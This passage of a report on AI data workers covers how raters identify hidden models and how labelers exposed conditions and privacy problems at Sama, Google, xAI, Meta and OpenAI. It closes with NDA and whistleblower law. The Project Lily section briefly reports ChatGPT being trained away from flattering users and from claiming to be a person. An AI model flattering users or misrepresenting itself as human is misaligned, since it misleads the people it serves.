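| Sun and colleagues: five chatbots | 97.1% | 20% |
| Sun and colleagues: four sizes of one model, Qwen2.5 | 59.8% | 25% |
| Modarres and colleagues: eight model families | 81.4% | 12.5% |
| Modarres and colleagues: two sizes of Llama 3.1 | 61.4% | 50% |
| Desai and colleagues: naming the developer, for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI texts | 99.8% | No list of options |
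| Desai and colleagues: naming the developer, for texts from eight others | 35.1% | No list of options |

The figures from Desai and colleagues are for Claude Fable 5.2, the best of the five chatbots they tried. Their experiment is the closest to a data worker's position. A worker has no labeled answers from an unreleased model, so a classifier like Sun's would have to attribute that model's answers to a different one. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training data, their classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 could recognize the developer even for two models released after it. A worker could copy one answer into a chatbot and ask which developer's model wrote it, although this would leak the answer.

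Fable 5.2 correctly named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts written by models released in 2026. It typically named an older model from the same developer. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports a similar gap, with a simple classifier identifying the model family 80.4% of the time and the individual model 49.6%. Blinding therefore probably still works when a developer asks people to compare two versions of its own model, which is when it most needs an unbiased choice. It is much less effective at hiding which developer is paying for the work, at least if that developer is one of the three largest.

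Workers for smaller developers may get a confident wrong answer. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude. Desai and colleagues consider this consistent with reports of distillation, in which a model is trained on another model's outputs and can pick up its habits. The tests also used fairly long, free-form pieces of writing. Modarres and colleagues saw accuracy drop sharply on tightly constrained tasks, so a worker would have less evidence for identifying the model behind a two-line answer to a factual question.

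Writing style can also identify people. Given one comment by a Reddit user with more than 500 posts in the past year, Fable 5.2 named the account 69% of the time. In principle, a vendor could try this on an anonymous complaint and find the writer's usual username, which is a risk for workers who share information under pseudonyms. The method depends on how much the person has already written in public. Opus 5.5 identified none of the accounts with no earlier activity in the subreddit.

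### Codenamed models on public sites

Developers also put unreleased models on public sites under invented names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 private models that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. The site let a few developers try many versions and publish only the best score, so the codenames also hid the versions that scored worse. The researchers identified private models on the site much as Anna had identified Sparrow, by asking "Who are you?" They linked 64 models to ten developers and could not identify another 14.

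In 2026 several Chinese developers did the same on OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to many companies' models, and on the Video Arena of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. GeekPark's *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026) lists the models and the companies that turned out to have made them.

| Public name | Appeared in 2026 | Identity |
|---|---|---|
| Pony Alpha | February | Early version of Zhipu's GLM-5 |
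| Hunter Alpha | March | Early version of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro |
| Elephant Alpha | April | Ling-2.6-flash, from Ant's Inclusion AI |
| HappyHorse | April | Video model from Alibaba's ATH team |
| Ox Alpha | August | Still unconfirmed on August 24 |

These codenames are meant to get developers talking about a free model, which is nearly the opposite of Pillbox Bratwurst's purpose. GeekPark describes the anonymity as a form of marketing. The testers have no NDA, so they can publish their guesses about the model. HappyHorse topped its ranking, ahead of models from ByteDance and Kuaishou, and after a few days of discussion Alibaba said the model was its own.

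They can also run tests that a data worker probably can't. Ben Davis, an independent researcher, tested Ox Alpha's tokenizer, the part of a model that cuts text into the units it processes. He sent 25 prompts to Ox Alpha and to Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and compared the number of units each counted. The counts matched every time apart from a constant difference of 75, as 李 reported in *神秘AI模型编程测试超越GPT-5.6和Claude*. Four test videos also used exactly as many units as they did on another Zhipu model. Davis said he was "99% sure" that Ox Alpha was Zhipu's. This is much stronger evidence than a resemblance in style, but it isn't proof, because anyone can download GLM-5.3 and another company could have built on it.

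Guesses from style alone are less reliable. When Union Alpha appeared on OpenRouter in September 2026, one user thought it sounded very much like GPT and others took it for a GLM model, according to AI前线's *神秘模型 Union Alpha 突袭*. At least one of those guesses was wrong. Mike Gannotti, who had run 157 tests on the model with his team, dismissed the community's fingerprinting as rumor.

Like data workers, public testers risk giving their work to a company they can't identify. Ox Alpha's unnamed provider kept every prompt, as Constantin (2026) noted in *A free AI model is winning over developers*. People who used Ox Alpha to repair their software were therefore giving their code to an unknown company.

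### Mistakes that come from missing context

Hiding the purpose of a task can make the answers worse. Google removed the context from a set of Reddit posts and sent them to workers in India, who labeled each with an emotion. Surge AI later had people familiar with American internet culture relabel the posts, and they judged 30% of the original labels wrong. The first workers had marked "hell yeah my brother" as annoyance and "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite" as love.

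The 30% figure comes from a vendor that sells better-informed labeling and so had an interest in a high number. The comparison also mixes two problems, because the first workers lacked the surrounding conversation and may not have known the slang even with it. Still, majority voting cannot fix errors like the one on the sarcastic McDonald's post, because three people who see the same sentence without its context are likely to misread it in the same way.

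Vendors try to make up for missing context with longer guidelines. When Dzieza signed up for Remotasks, the instructions for labeling clothing in photographs had grown to 43 printed pages. Shoes counted but flippers didn't, and a shirt's reflection in a mirror counted as a shirt. Much of this detail was unavoidable, because models need consistent labels and engineers keep finding new exceptions. But workers who knew what the product was for could often settle new cases sensibly without another rule. Each added rule makes the guidelines longer, and they are the one document that splitting the work into small tasks can't protect.

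Even people who know what a project is for can disagree about ratings. In an early project on summarizing text, OpenAI's own researchers agreed on whether a summary was good only 60% of the time. DeepMind's researchers met weekly to re-rate some of Sparrow's answers and discuss the difficult ones, and four of them once debated whether the chatbot had assumed a user's gender. But these researchers knew what they were building and could ask each other what the rule was meant to achieve. Workers alone on a platform have to guess, and on Remotasks a wrong guess could get them removed from the project.

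Closing chat channels takes away the other source of help. When Mercor moved the Instagram workers to Nova, it deleted all but two of the Slack channels, including those for support and help, and turned off direct messages. Mercor may have wanted order more than secrecy, but the effect on the work was the same. There were no team leads, and workers asked in the main channels whether they could start or had to repeat assessments they had already passed. "Nobody knows what's going on," said Lindsay, a graphic designer on the project.

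## Workers who talked to journalists and lawmakers, from 2023

From 2023, data workers on chatbot projects began talking to reporters and writing to politicians. They have mostly talked about working conditions: low pay, short deadlines, and text so disturbing that some couldn't forget it. Fewer described what users had typed or filmed in private, as voice-assistant reviewers did in 2019. Hardly anyone came forward to expose a developer's plans for a model, but reporters learned some of those plans from documents workers showed them as evidence.

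### Sama workers and toxic text for OpenAI

In November 2021 OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of snippets of text to Sama, an outsourcing firm with workers in Kenya. OpenAI wanted labeled examples of hate speech, violence and sexual abuse to train a detector that would keep such material out of ChatGPT's answers. Some snippets described child sexual abuse, torture and suicide in graphic detail. The project became public in January 2023, when TIME published *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023).

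Four of the workers talked to Perrigo anonymously because they feared for their livelihoods. TIME also reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents from Sama and OpenAI, including payslips. OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, while the labelers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Sama replied that the rate also covered its infrastructure, benefits and supervisors, and that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour, but it would not say which jobs paid that much.

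The workers and Sama also disagreed about the workload. Three workers said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes, and a passage could run to well over 1,000 words. Sama said the target was 70, which allows nearly eight minutes each. All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally and that counseling was rare and unhelpful. Sama said its therapists were available at any time. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and had left pay and counseling to Sama.

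TIME's documents also described a second project, a pilot in which Sama collected a sample of 1,400 images for OpenAI in February 2022. A billing document listed some of them as "C4", OpenAI's internal label for child sexual abuse. OpenAI confirmed that it had received the images but said it had never wanted any in that category and had not opened them. It blamed a miscommunication. Sama said that OpenAI had added instructions about illegal categories after the work began. Sama ended the pilot and then canceled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early.

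Four employees said their managers gave them another reason for the cancellation, a TIME investigation of Sama's content moderation for Facebook published on February 14, 2022. Three days after it appeared, Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, told senior executives on Slack that the company would wind down the OpenAI work. Both reasons could be true. Most of the roughly three dozen labelers moved to lower-paid projects without their monthly bonus of about $70 for explicit content, and others lost their jobs. One said they had told the company that the work "was a way to provide for our families".

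Columbia Journalism Review also credits the Facebook story with leading to a lawsuit against Facebook in Kenya and a successful vote to form a union. Some workers who had labeled text for OpenAI then gave up their anonymity. In July 2023, four former Sama workers, including Mophat Okinyi and Richard Mathenge, petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate the conditions on the project. In May 2024, 97 Kenyan data labelers and content moderators wrote an open letter to President Biden because American companies were buying their work, and compared their conditions to modern slavery.

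### Ed Stackhouse's letter to Congress

Ed Stackhouse had been rating results for Google for about ten years when he wrote to Congress in May 2023. He worked for the vendor Appen, and his job had come to include checking answers from Bard, the chatbot that preceded Gemini. He warned that the pace Appen's raters had to keep would make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product. He said raters often had too little time to evaluate longer answers.

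Two weeks later Appen fired him and other raters who had spent nearly a year pushing for better pay and conditions. Six of them filed a complaint with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces workers' right to organize. The complaint named Google and Appen as joint employers, according to the Alphabet Workers Union, which represents workers at Google's parent company and its contractors. The union later announced that Appen had taken the workers back. The raters had won their first raise in January 2023 but still earned less than $15 an hour, the minimum Google said it expected its contractors to pay.

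Reporters also obtained the raters' instructions, which made Stackhouse's warning harder to dismiss. Fortune (2023) described an example about the evidence a rater could use to determine the right dose of Lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Google said that raters who worried about accuracy may have been testing tone or presentation, and that their ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models". A rater grading only tone doesn't need to know the right dose, but this example would give that rater good reason to think otherwise. Google's second point is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a hurried rating can still affect the answers indirectly, through a reward model.

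On September 13, 2023, Stackhouse drove from North Carolina to Washington, where senators were holding a closed forum on AI with the heads of the largest companies. *Statement from Ed Stackhouse* (Alphabet Workers Union, 2023) gives his pay as $14.50 an hour and his advice to lawmakers as "don't trust Google, trust Google workers". The same day, Representative Pramila Jayapal and Senator Edward Markey led colleagues in writing to nine companies about underpaid and overworked data workers. The letter put public pressure on the companies but did not compel them to answer. *Rep. Jayapal, Sen. Markey Lead Colleagues in Demanding Answers from AI Companies* (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, 2023) lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and the vendor Scale AI among the recipients.

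Stackhouse's job was still not secure, because the labor complaint that got six workers their jobs back could not make Alphabet keep buying from Appen. In January 2024 Alphabet told Appen that it would end all contracts between them on March 19. Those contracts brought in about a third of Appen's revenue, and Alphabet Workers Union's *Appen Contractors Speak Out Against Contract Cancellation* (2024) estimated that the decision would affect at least 2,000 workers in the United States and Canada. The cancellation came eight months after the letter and covered far more people than the Bard raters, so it is weak evidence of retaliation.

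Raters at GlobalLogic, another Google vendor, ran into similar trouble in 2025, though their dispute was about workers talking to each other. The Nation (2025) reported that GlobalLogic, which belongs to Hitachi, had about 1,400 raters on its Google contract and fired one of their most prominent organizers in February. Eidelson (2025), in *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*, reported that the union accused the vendor of illegally restricting conversations about pay and firing a worker for starting them. According to The Nation, the workers had little legal recourse because President Trump had left the labor board unable to function.

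Some of them also shared Stackhouse's doubts about quality. In September 2025 the sociologist Casilli (2025) reproduced a Guardian report on the people who rate Gemini, in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*. One rater said that increasingly tight time limits had made her question her own work and therefore the reliability of the AI. She and Stackhouse made the same complaint about Google's chatbots two years apart and worked for different vendors, so it is harder to blame Appen alone. Neither could measure how many errors reached users.

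### xAI's tutors and Meta's chatbot reviewers

xAI calls its data workers "tutors" and hires many of them directly, so a tutor who talks to the press is defying the developer itself and not a vendor. Several did so in 2025. Business Insider reported in February, from interviews and internal documents, that xAI's guidelines told tutors to watch for "woke ideology" in answers from its chatbot, Grok. In July it described Project Skippy, in which more than 200 workers recorded their own faces to help Grok learn to interpret expressions. Some tutors had refused because they worried about how the company might use the recordings.

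These reports came closer than most to exposing plans for a model. The guidelines showed how xAI wanted Grok to handle politics, and Skippy suggested that the company was working on a chatbot that could read people's faces. But the tutors who complained about Skippy objected to what their employer was asking of them.

In September Business Insider published accounts from more than 30 current and former xAI workers. Twelve said they had seen sexually explicit material, including users' requests for AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Earlier that month xAI had laid off about 500 tutors, roughly a third of the team, and said it wanted more specialists and fewer generalists. There is no good evidence that the layoffs were punishment for talking, but they meant that several hundred former tutors no longer risked losing a job at xAI if they talked.

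Contractors who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots spoke to Business Insider in August 2025, mainly about users' privacy. They said Meta left more personal details unredacted than other clients did. Users can't check this, but someone who does the same task for several developers can notice that one of them removes less. The claim was still an impression rather than a count, and the workers may have remembered the worst conversations best. Meta said it deliberately limits the personal information contractors see and tells them how to handle it.

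### Footage from Meta's smart glasses

After the Facebook and OpenAI contracts, Sama gave up content moderation and text work to focus on labeling images and video, but its workers in Nairobi still saw material they found hard to watch. In late February 2026, two Swedish newspapers, Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, reported that Sama's workers were reviewing footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. The footage showed people undressing, using the toilet and having sex, and it sometimes showed their bank cards. Fortune (2026) quoted one worker as saying, "We see everything, from living rooms to naked bodies."

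The newspapers spoke to more than 30 Sama employees, according to PiunikaWeb (2026), and TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses say they see users’ most intimate* adds that they also interviewed current and former Meta staff. That many witnesses leave little doubt that intimate footage reached the labelers, but their accounts don't establish what share of the footage was intimate.

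One worker told Svenska Dagbladet that the people in the videos probably didn't know they were recording. UploadVR suggests this could happen because Meta had changed the glasses so that an ordinary question, such as "Hey Meta, what kind of plant is this?", could make them take a picture for the AI assistant. The change made the assistant more useful, but it also meant that the glasses could photograph a bedroom if they mistook another sound for "Hey Meta". With Live AI, available in the United States and Canada, they could capture video. Accidental activations had caused the same problem with the 2019 voice recordings.

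Meta had partly disclosed the practice in its terms, which said that it would review users' interactions with its AI in some cases (Business Standard, 2026). But it advertised the glasses as "built with your privacy in mind", and The Decoder found that users could not turn off the processing of speech, text and images that the assistant needed to work. Buyers who had read the advertising but not the terms would not have expected a stranger in Nairobi to see what the glasses captured, and few would have found out if the workers had not spoken out.

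To prevent leaks, Sama did not let workers bring personal devices into the office, but such a rule can't stop people from describing what they saw. A description also protects the user's privacy better than a copy, because it tells the public what contractors see without showing the user's body to anyone else. By contrast, the workers who posted the Roomba images of 2020 in private groups showed an intimate photograph to more strangers.

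Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the story appeared, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026), which cites the BBC. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses* reports that 1,108 workers received six days' notice. It also reports a class action and investigations by regulators in Britain and Kenya. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the disclosure played a part. Meta could hardly have kept the arrangement unchanged while regulators were asking about it.

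The OECD's *Meta's AI Smart Glasses Lead to Worker Harm and Privacy Violations* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reads as if all of the more than 1,100 workers had reported what they saw. The newspapers' figure suggests that only around 3% of them had spoken to a reporter, so almost everyone who lost work had kept the secret. When workers who kept quiet can lose work too, they have a reason to discourage each other from talking, even if no contract mentions it.

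### Project Lily

On September 14, 2026, the technology news site 404 Media published an account of Project Lily, OpenAI's review of real ChatGPT conversations. Its reporter, Cox, had seen instruction guides, Slack channels, the rating system and some users' prompts, and had interviewed at least one person who worked with these materials. The evidence was unusually complete because it included both OpenAI's instructions to reviewers and prompts the reviewers received.

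A reviewer picks a task from a dashboard and reads the user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation around it. The reviewer then summarizes what the user seems to want, which means committing to one reading of the request before judging any replies. Finally, the reviewer rates and critiques several ChatGPT replies. If someone had asked how to tell her sister that she couldn't afford to come to the wedding, for example, the summary might say that she wanted to decline without causing offense, and the reviewer would mark down a reply that lectured her about saving money.

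Reviewers sometimes see a summary of the user's past conversations above the prompt, which can help them judge whether a reply suits that person. The summary may also show them personal context from much earlier conversations, even when the user has only asked a harmless question about recipes.

The guides revealed that OpenAI was having reviewers train ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as a person. ChatGPT could say "I found some information" but not "as a chef, I like to...", according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026). One reviewer called the job "very rote" and complained that the rules kept changing and often contradicted each other. The job paid more than $50 an hour, many times what Sama's labelers had earned, so low pay was probably not the reason for this leak.

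OpenAI told Cox that it runs conversations through a version of its Privacy Filter before reviewers see them. This is a small language model that looks for eight kinds of private detail: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. It replaces each one with a label. In a public test, OpenAI measured its recall, the share of private details it caught, at about 98%. If it catches each detail with that probability, and misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through in a conversation containing ten is:

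1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18%

The real figure could be higher or lower. OpenAI uses a version adapted to its own work, which should help, since further training on one specialized task raised the filter's overall score on that task from 54% to 96%. But real conversations are messier than a test set. The Decoder notes that the filter is more likely to miss names that are rare or uncommon in a region, so some users get less protection. None of the filter's eight categories covers an illness, a job or an affair. OpenAI warns that the filter is "not an anonymization tool".

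There is a good case for what Cox's sources did. ChatGPT had more than 900 million users, most of whom probably didn't realize that a person might read their conversations, and some users asked the chatbot in their prompts to keep the contents to itself. OpenAI's policy said that authorized staff and "trusted service providers" might see users' content, and people could opt out of having their conversations used for training. But few people read the policy, so it didn't give them much of a choice. The story gave readers a reason to check the setting.

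The case against them is also serious. OpenAI had given the reviewers access to private conversations on condition that they kept them confidential, and the guides told them to escalate any personal information they found. Instead, someone showed users' prompts to a news outlet without the users' consent. To protect the sources, Cox quoted none of the prompts, which also protected the users. The guides and Slack channels alone could have proved that the project existed, but the prompts were needed to show what got past the filter, although OpenAI acknowledged when asked that sensitive details sometimes did.

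Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI on September 16, two days after the article. They say the company misled them about how private their conversations were, because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of them without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The "millions" figure is the plaintiffs' allegation, while 404 Media reported hundreds of reviewers and a massive stream of prompts. The two accounts are consistent, since 500 people each reviewing 40 conversations a day would get through a million in 50 working days.

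OpenAI will probably argue that users consented. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reported that the company had made that argument in a different privacy suit in August 2026, saying its terms and privacy policy "expressly inform users" that it may disclose their prompts to third parties. The plaintiffs' best answer is that permission to share data with a third party is not the same as a plain warning that someone there will read it. In Europe, OpenAI could not leave that warning to its vendors. Constantin cites a 2025 ruling by the European Union's top court that the company that collects people's data must inform them.

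## What a nondisclosure agreement can and cannot forbid

The reviewers on Project Lily had agreed to keep users' conversations confidential, but someone showed the conversations to a reporter. That broke the agreement, though courts don't enforce every term of a contract. Several laws let people take confidential material to a regulator whatever they have signed, and a few protect people who go to the press. But legislators wrote these laws mostly for employees, and most data workers are independent contractors.

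### What workers agree to

The NDA is often just one section of the terms that a worker accepts when registering. People who label data on HumanSignal's platform promise in its *Contractor Terms of Use* to hold the company's materials, and anything they produce from them, "in the strictest confidence", with no end date. They may not make copies without permission, and they must delete any they still have when the contract ends.

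Toloka (2026), a Dutch company that runs the Mindrift platform, treats nearly everything a worker learns on the job as confidential, including guidelines and customers' names. Read literally, this covers what a task pays, because the price is part of the task's terms. The duty lasts while the worker has an account and for five years afterwards, or indefinitely for other people's personal data. Five years is a long time for chatbot guidelines, given that ChatGPT did not exist five years before December 2026.

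Outlier's *Community Guidelines*, which apply to all of Scale AI's platforms, forbid workers to share instructions or screenshots, even with other contributors. The video calls Victor held for other Remotasks workers would break this rule. Mercor states more clearly what contractors may discuss. They can publicly describe its interviews, onboarding and management, and can say in general terms that they wrote coding problems models couldn't solve. They can't discuss clients or post screenshots.

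Workers have little chance to negotiate. Mercor gives every contractor the same agreement and won't change individual clauses, although people can read it before they sign. The developer may also be able to enforce a promise a worker made only to the vendor. HumanSignal wrote its confidentiality section to benefit any company that has entrusted it with information, so a worker could owe secrecy to a client without knowing the client's name.

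Some duties continue after the work stops. Claru's *Annotator Master Services Agreement* allows requests for a worker's business records until a year after her last project, to check that she kept the company's secrets. Moonvalley's *Annotator Master Services Agreement* has the same clause.

Disputes usually go to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge or jury. HumanSignal's workers also give up the right to bring class actions, and the arbitration is confidential, so other workers may never find out how an arbitrator interpreted the NDA they all accepted. HumanSignal limits what it can owe a worker to the fees she earned from it in the previous twelve months, or $1,000 if she earned nothing, but it doesn't limit what she may have to reimburse if her breach leads to a claim against the company.

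HumanSignal lets its workers give documents to any federal, state or local agency without telling the company, and lets them discuss their own pay. Toloka tells workers based in the United States that its arbitration rules don't prevent them from reporting to government agencies. But its confidentiality section has a much narrower exception, for information that the law requires a worker to hand over when an agency asks. A cautious worker could easily conclude that she has to wait for the agency to contact her.

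### Pay, conditions and the meaning of "employee"

American employees have the right to talk about their pay and working conditions, even if their NDA forbids it. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together to improve them, and this can include talking to a reporter. The section doesn't give them a general right to publish a client's guidelines. A rater could tell a newspaper that she had two minutes to check a medical answer, but she would have much weaker legal protection if she handed over the scoring instructions.

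The National Labor Relations Act excludes independent contractors. The raters Appen fired along with Ed Stackhouse complained to the labor board as employees. A contractor who did identical work for another vendor would first have to persuade the board that the vendor had misclassified her. The board considers, among other factors, how much control the company has over the work and whether the worker is really running her own business.

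California has a stricter test for its own labor laws. It generally presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company can prove three things: that it doesn't control how she works, that the work is outside its usual business, and that she has an independent business of the same kind. HumanSignal's contract, which is under California law, states all three, presumably because its lawyers had the test in mind. But a court looks at the actual working relationship, so these statements don't settle the matter, and a company that runs an annotation platform might struggle to show that annotation is outside its usual business.

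### Trade secrets and the SEC

A trade secret is information that is valuable because other people don't have it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Unpublished guidelines could well qualify. A company can sue someone who discloses a trade secret even without a breach of contract claim. Trade secret law also gives contractors their clearest protection in American law.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (18 U.S.C. § 1833(b)) gives immunity to anyone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers revealing the secret in a court filing made under seal. The act requires employers to tell their workers about the immunity, explicitly including contractors and consultants. A company that leaves this notice out of its contract cannot recover double damages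 or legal fees from the worker under the act.

The immunity doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or reports of a danger that breaks no law. It applies only to trade secret claims, so a vendor could still sue for breach of contract. The worker would then have to argue that enforcing the NDA against a report to the authorities would violate public policy. Many courts would be sympathetic, but she would need a lawyer to make the argument. The immunity also doesn't require the vendor to keep giving her work.

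The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, restricts NDAs directly through Rule 21F-17. The rule forbids anyone to impede an individual from telling SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It covers contractors, and the SEC has enforced it against private companies as well as listed ones. It applies only to reports about securities law, so a worker could use it to report that a developer had lied to investors about a data breach, but not to report that raters were underpaid.

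### Laws for AI whistleblowers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most powerful models from silencing or punishing certain employees who report safety problems. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) criticizes the law's high threshold, since the danger must involve more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Employees can also report violations of SB 53 itself. For data workers, the bigger obstacle is that the law covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It doesn't cover a vendor's contractor whose job is to get an unreleased model to explain how to make a weapon, even though she may see such a risk before anyone else.

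New York offers better protection. Since 2022, its general whistleblower law has covered individual contractors who carry out a company's work. They can report violations of the law and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety to a legislature or a regulator. Sayidali and colleagues single out New York as an exception among the states because the dangers don't need to be illegal.

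U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on May 15, 2025. The bill covers current and former independent contractors. They could report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger, to a regulator, the attorney general, a member of Congress or a supervisor. A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, and go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay. Employers could not use an NDA or an arbitration clause to take any of these rights away. The bill doesn't list reporters among the people a worker may tell.

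The long chain between the developer and the worker could still weaken her protection. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays a worker for work she does for them. A vendor fits this definition well, but a developer that pays only the vendor could argue that it isn't her employer. She might then have no claim if the developer demanded her removal. Warning the developer's safety team also might not count as a protected internal report, because the bill covers reports to people who work for her employer.

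The bill would also protect people who report leaks, since it covers any security lapse that could let somebody steal a state-of-the-art AI system. A contractor who found that a vendor had exposed the login for an unreleased model could probably report it to a regulator under this provision. An exposed rubric would be a harder case, because a rubric isn't an AI system.

Grassley argued in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that AI companies' alleged use of restrictive NDAs discourages employees from reporting wrongdoing. Twenty-two groups wrote in support of the bill, which had not passed by August 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The original bill already covered contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with extending protection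 to them. According to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, the full House and a Senate committee had each passed a version of the defense bill by mid-October. The full Senate still had to vote, and the two chambers had to agree on a text.

A newer proposal better fits what data workers have exposed. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against companies that deceive consumers, for example about who reads their private conversations. It has no comprehensive program to protect and reward whistleblowers, according to Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026). The bill she and two colleagues introduced on October 9, 2026, would create one. Its sponsors say it protects current and former employees, so contractors might again have to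 prove that they are effectively employees.

### Europe includes the self-employed

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers self-employed people, former workers and anyone working under a contractor, subcontractor or supplier, so a data worker doesn't have to prove that she is an employee. She needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and concerns a breach of EU law in an area the directive lists, such as privacy, consumer protection or product safety. An NDA cannot waive these rights.

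The directive also bans retaliation against the worker, including the early termination of a contract for services. If she shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the law presumes the harm was retaliation, and the company has to prove otherwise. This helps workers on platforms, which can close an account without explanation.

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the directive to reports of violations of that act, and has applied since August 2, 2026. A contractor who learned that a developer was hiding a serious incident from the European Commission's AI Office could report it to that office. Before that date, she would have needed to connect the problem to another area the directive covers, such as data protection.

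The directive generally doesn't cover low pay, although individual countries can add it. Another EU law, the Platform Work Directive, helps workers discuss pay among themselves. It requires digital labor platforms to let workers, including the self-employed, contact each other privately, and the platforms may not read the messages. Countries had to put it into national law by December 2, 2026. A vendor covered by the Platform Work Directive would find it hard to justify turning off direct messages, as Mercor did on its Nova project.

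### Employees and petitioners in Kenya

Many Kenyan data workers are employees of outsourcing firms, as the labelers at Sama were, so they have some protection that an American contractor lacks. Under Kenya's Employment Act, an employer can't fairly dismiss a worker for making a complaint against it, unless the complaint is irresponsible and baseless. A court can award up to twelve months' pay for an unfair dismissal.

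Kenya's parliament has considered several whistleblower bills, but the Access to Information Act of 2016 already offers a useful protection. Section 16 forbids penalizing a person, in employment or under a contract, for disclosing confidential information in the public interest. The act automatically treats a disclosure to a law enforcement agency or an appropriate public body as being in the public interest, while someone who goes to a newspaper has to show that the disclosure meets that standard.

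Everyone in Kenya also has a constitutional right to petition parliament, which the former Sama workers used in 2023. They could describe low pay and traumatic material without attaching any of OpenAI's instructions.

### Three workers with the same guidelines

Suppose an American contractor in Texas, a self-employed Dutch worker and a Kenyan employee of a vendor all review chatbot conversations for the same developer, using the same 40-page guidelines. According to page 12, reviewers should continue when they see a user's name next to medical details, although the developer has promised users that reviewers never see the two together. Each worker is considering sending the guidelines to a regulator, a legislator or a reporter.

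| Worker | Regulator | Legislator | Reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| American contractor | Immune from trade secret claims, but could lose her account | Probably immune if she sends it in confidence | No immunity |
| Dutch contractor | Protected from lawsuits and retaliation | Uncertain | Protected under certain conditions |
| Kenyan employee | Protected if it is an appropriate public body | May petition, but the attachment is riskier | Must show a public interest |

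The American's best choice is the FTC, since the guidelines suggest that the developer deceived consumers. A member of Congress is a federal official in the ordinary sense, so the trade secret immunity probably also covers sending the document to one. But the American has to send it in confidence and solely to report a suspected violation. If she hopes page 12 will be shown at a televised hearing, the developer's lawyers will say that she wanted publicity. SB 53 doesn't help her, and the SEC rule would help only if the broken promise had also misled investors.

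The Dutch worker can go straight to her country's data protection authority. If it takes no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases, the directive protects her when she goes to a reporter. She doesn't have to wait if the public is in imminent danger or if she has good reason to expect retaliation or a cover-up. A member of parliament isn't normally one of the authorities covered by the directive, so if she writes to one privately, she might have to rely on Dutch law for protection.

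The Kenyan worker can take page 12 to the data protection commissioner. She could also write to the FTC, and the American immunity would protect her from a trade secret claim in the United States, but it wouldn't stop her employer in Nairobi from firing her. If she petitions parliament, describing the instruction would be safer than attaching it, because other people may be able to read the petition.

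All three would be wise to send only page 12. The rest of the guidelines might describe how the developer wants its next chatbot to answer questions about elections or divorce, which has nothing to do with the broken promise. European law protects a disclosure if the worker had reasonable grounds to think it was necessary to reveal the breach, and sending 39 irrelevant pages would be difficult to defend.

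### Why losing an account matters more than a lawsuit

Vendors and developers have little to gain financially from suing most data workers. A Sama labeler earning $2 an hour, the top of the range TIME reported, would have made $4,500 in 50 weeks of 45 hours. A $30,000 lawsuit would cost the company more than six years of her pay, and she couldn't afford the damages. It would also draw attention to the story the company wanted to suppress. Even Thomas Le Bonniec, who put his name to the Siri disclosures, reports no lawsuit from Apple. Scale AI did sue over its trade secrets in 2025, but the defendants were the rival vendor Mercor and a former employee.

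A company might still sue to frighten others, or to get a court order against further disclosures. HumanSignal reserves the right to seek such an order, and its workers acknowledge in advance that a breach may cause irreparable harm. An order is most useful before a document reaches a reporter, because it can't undo what readers learn from a published story.

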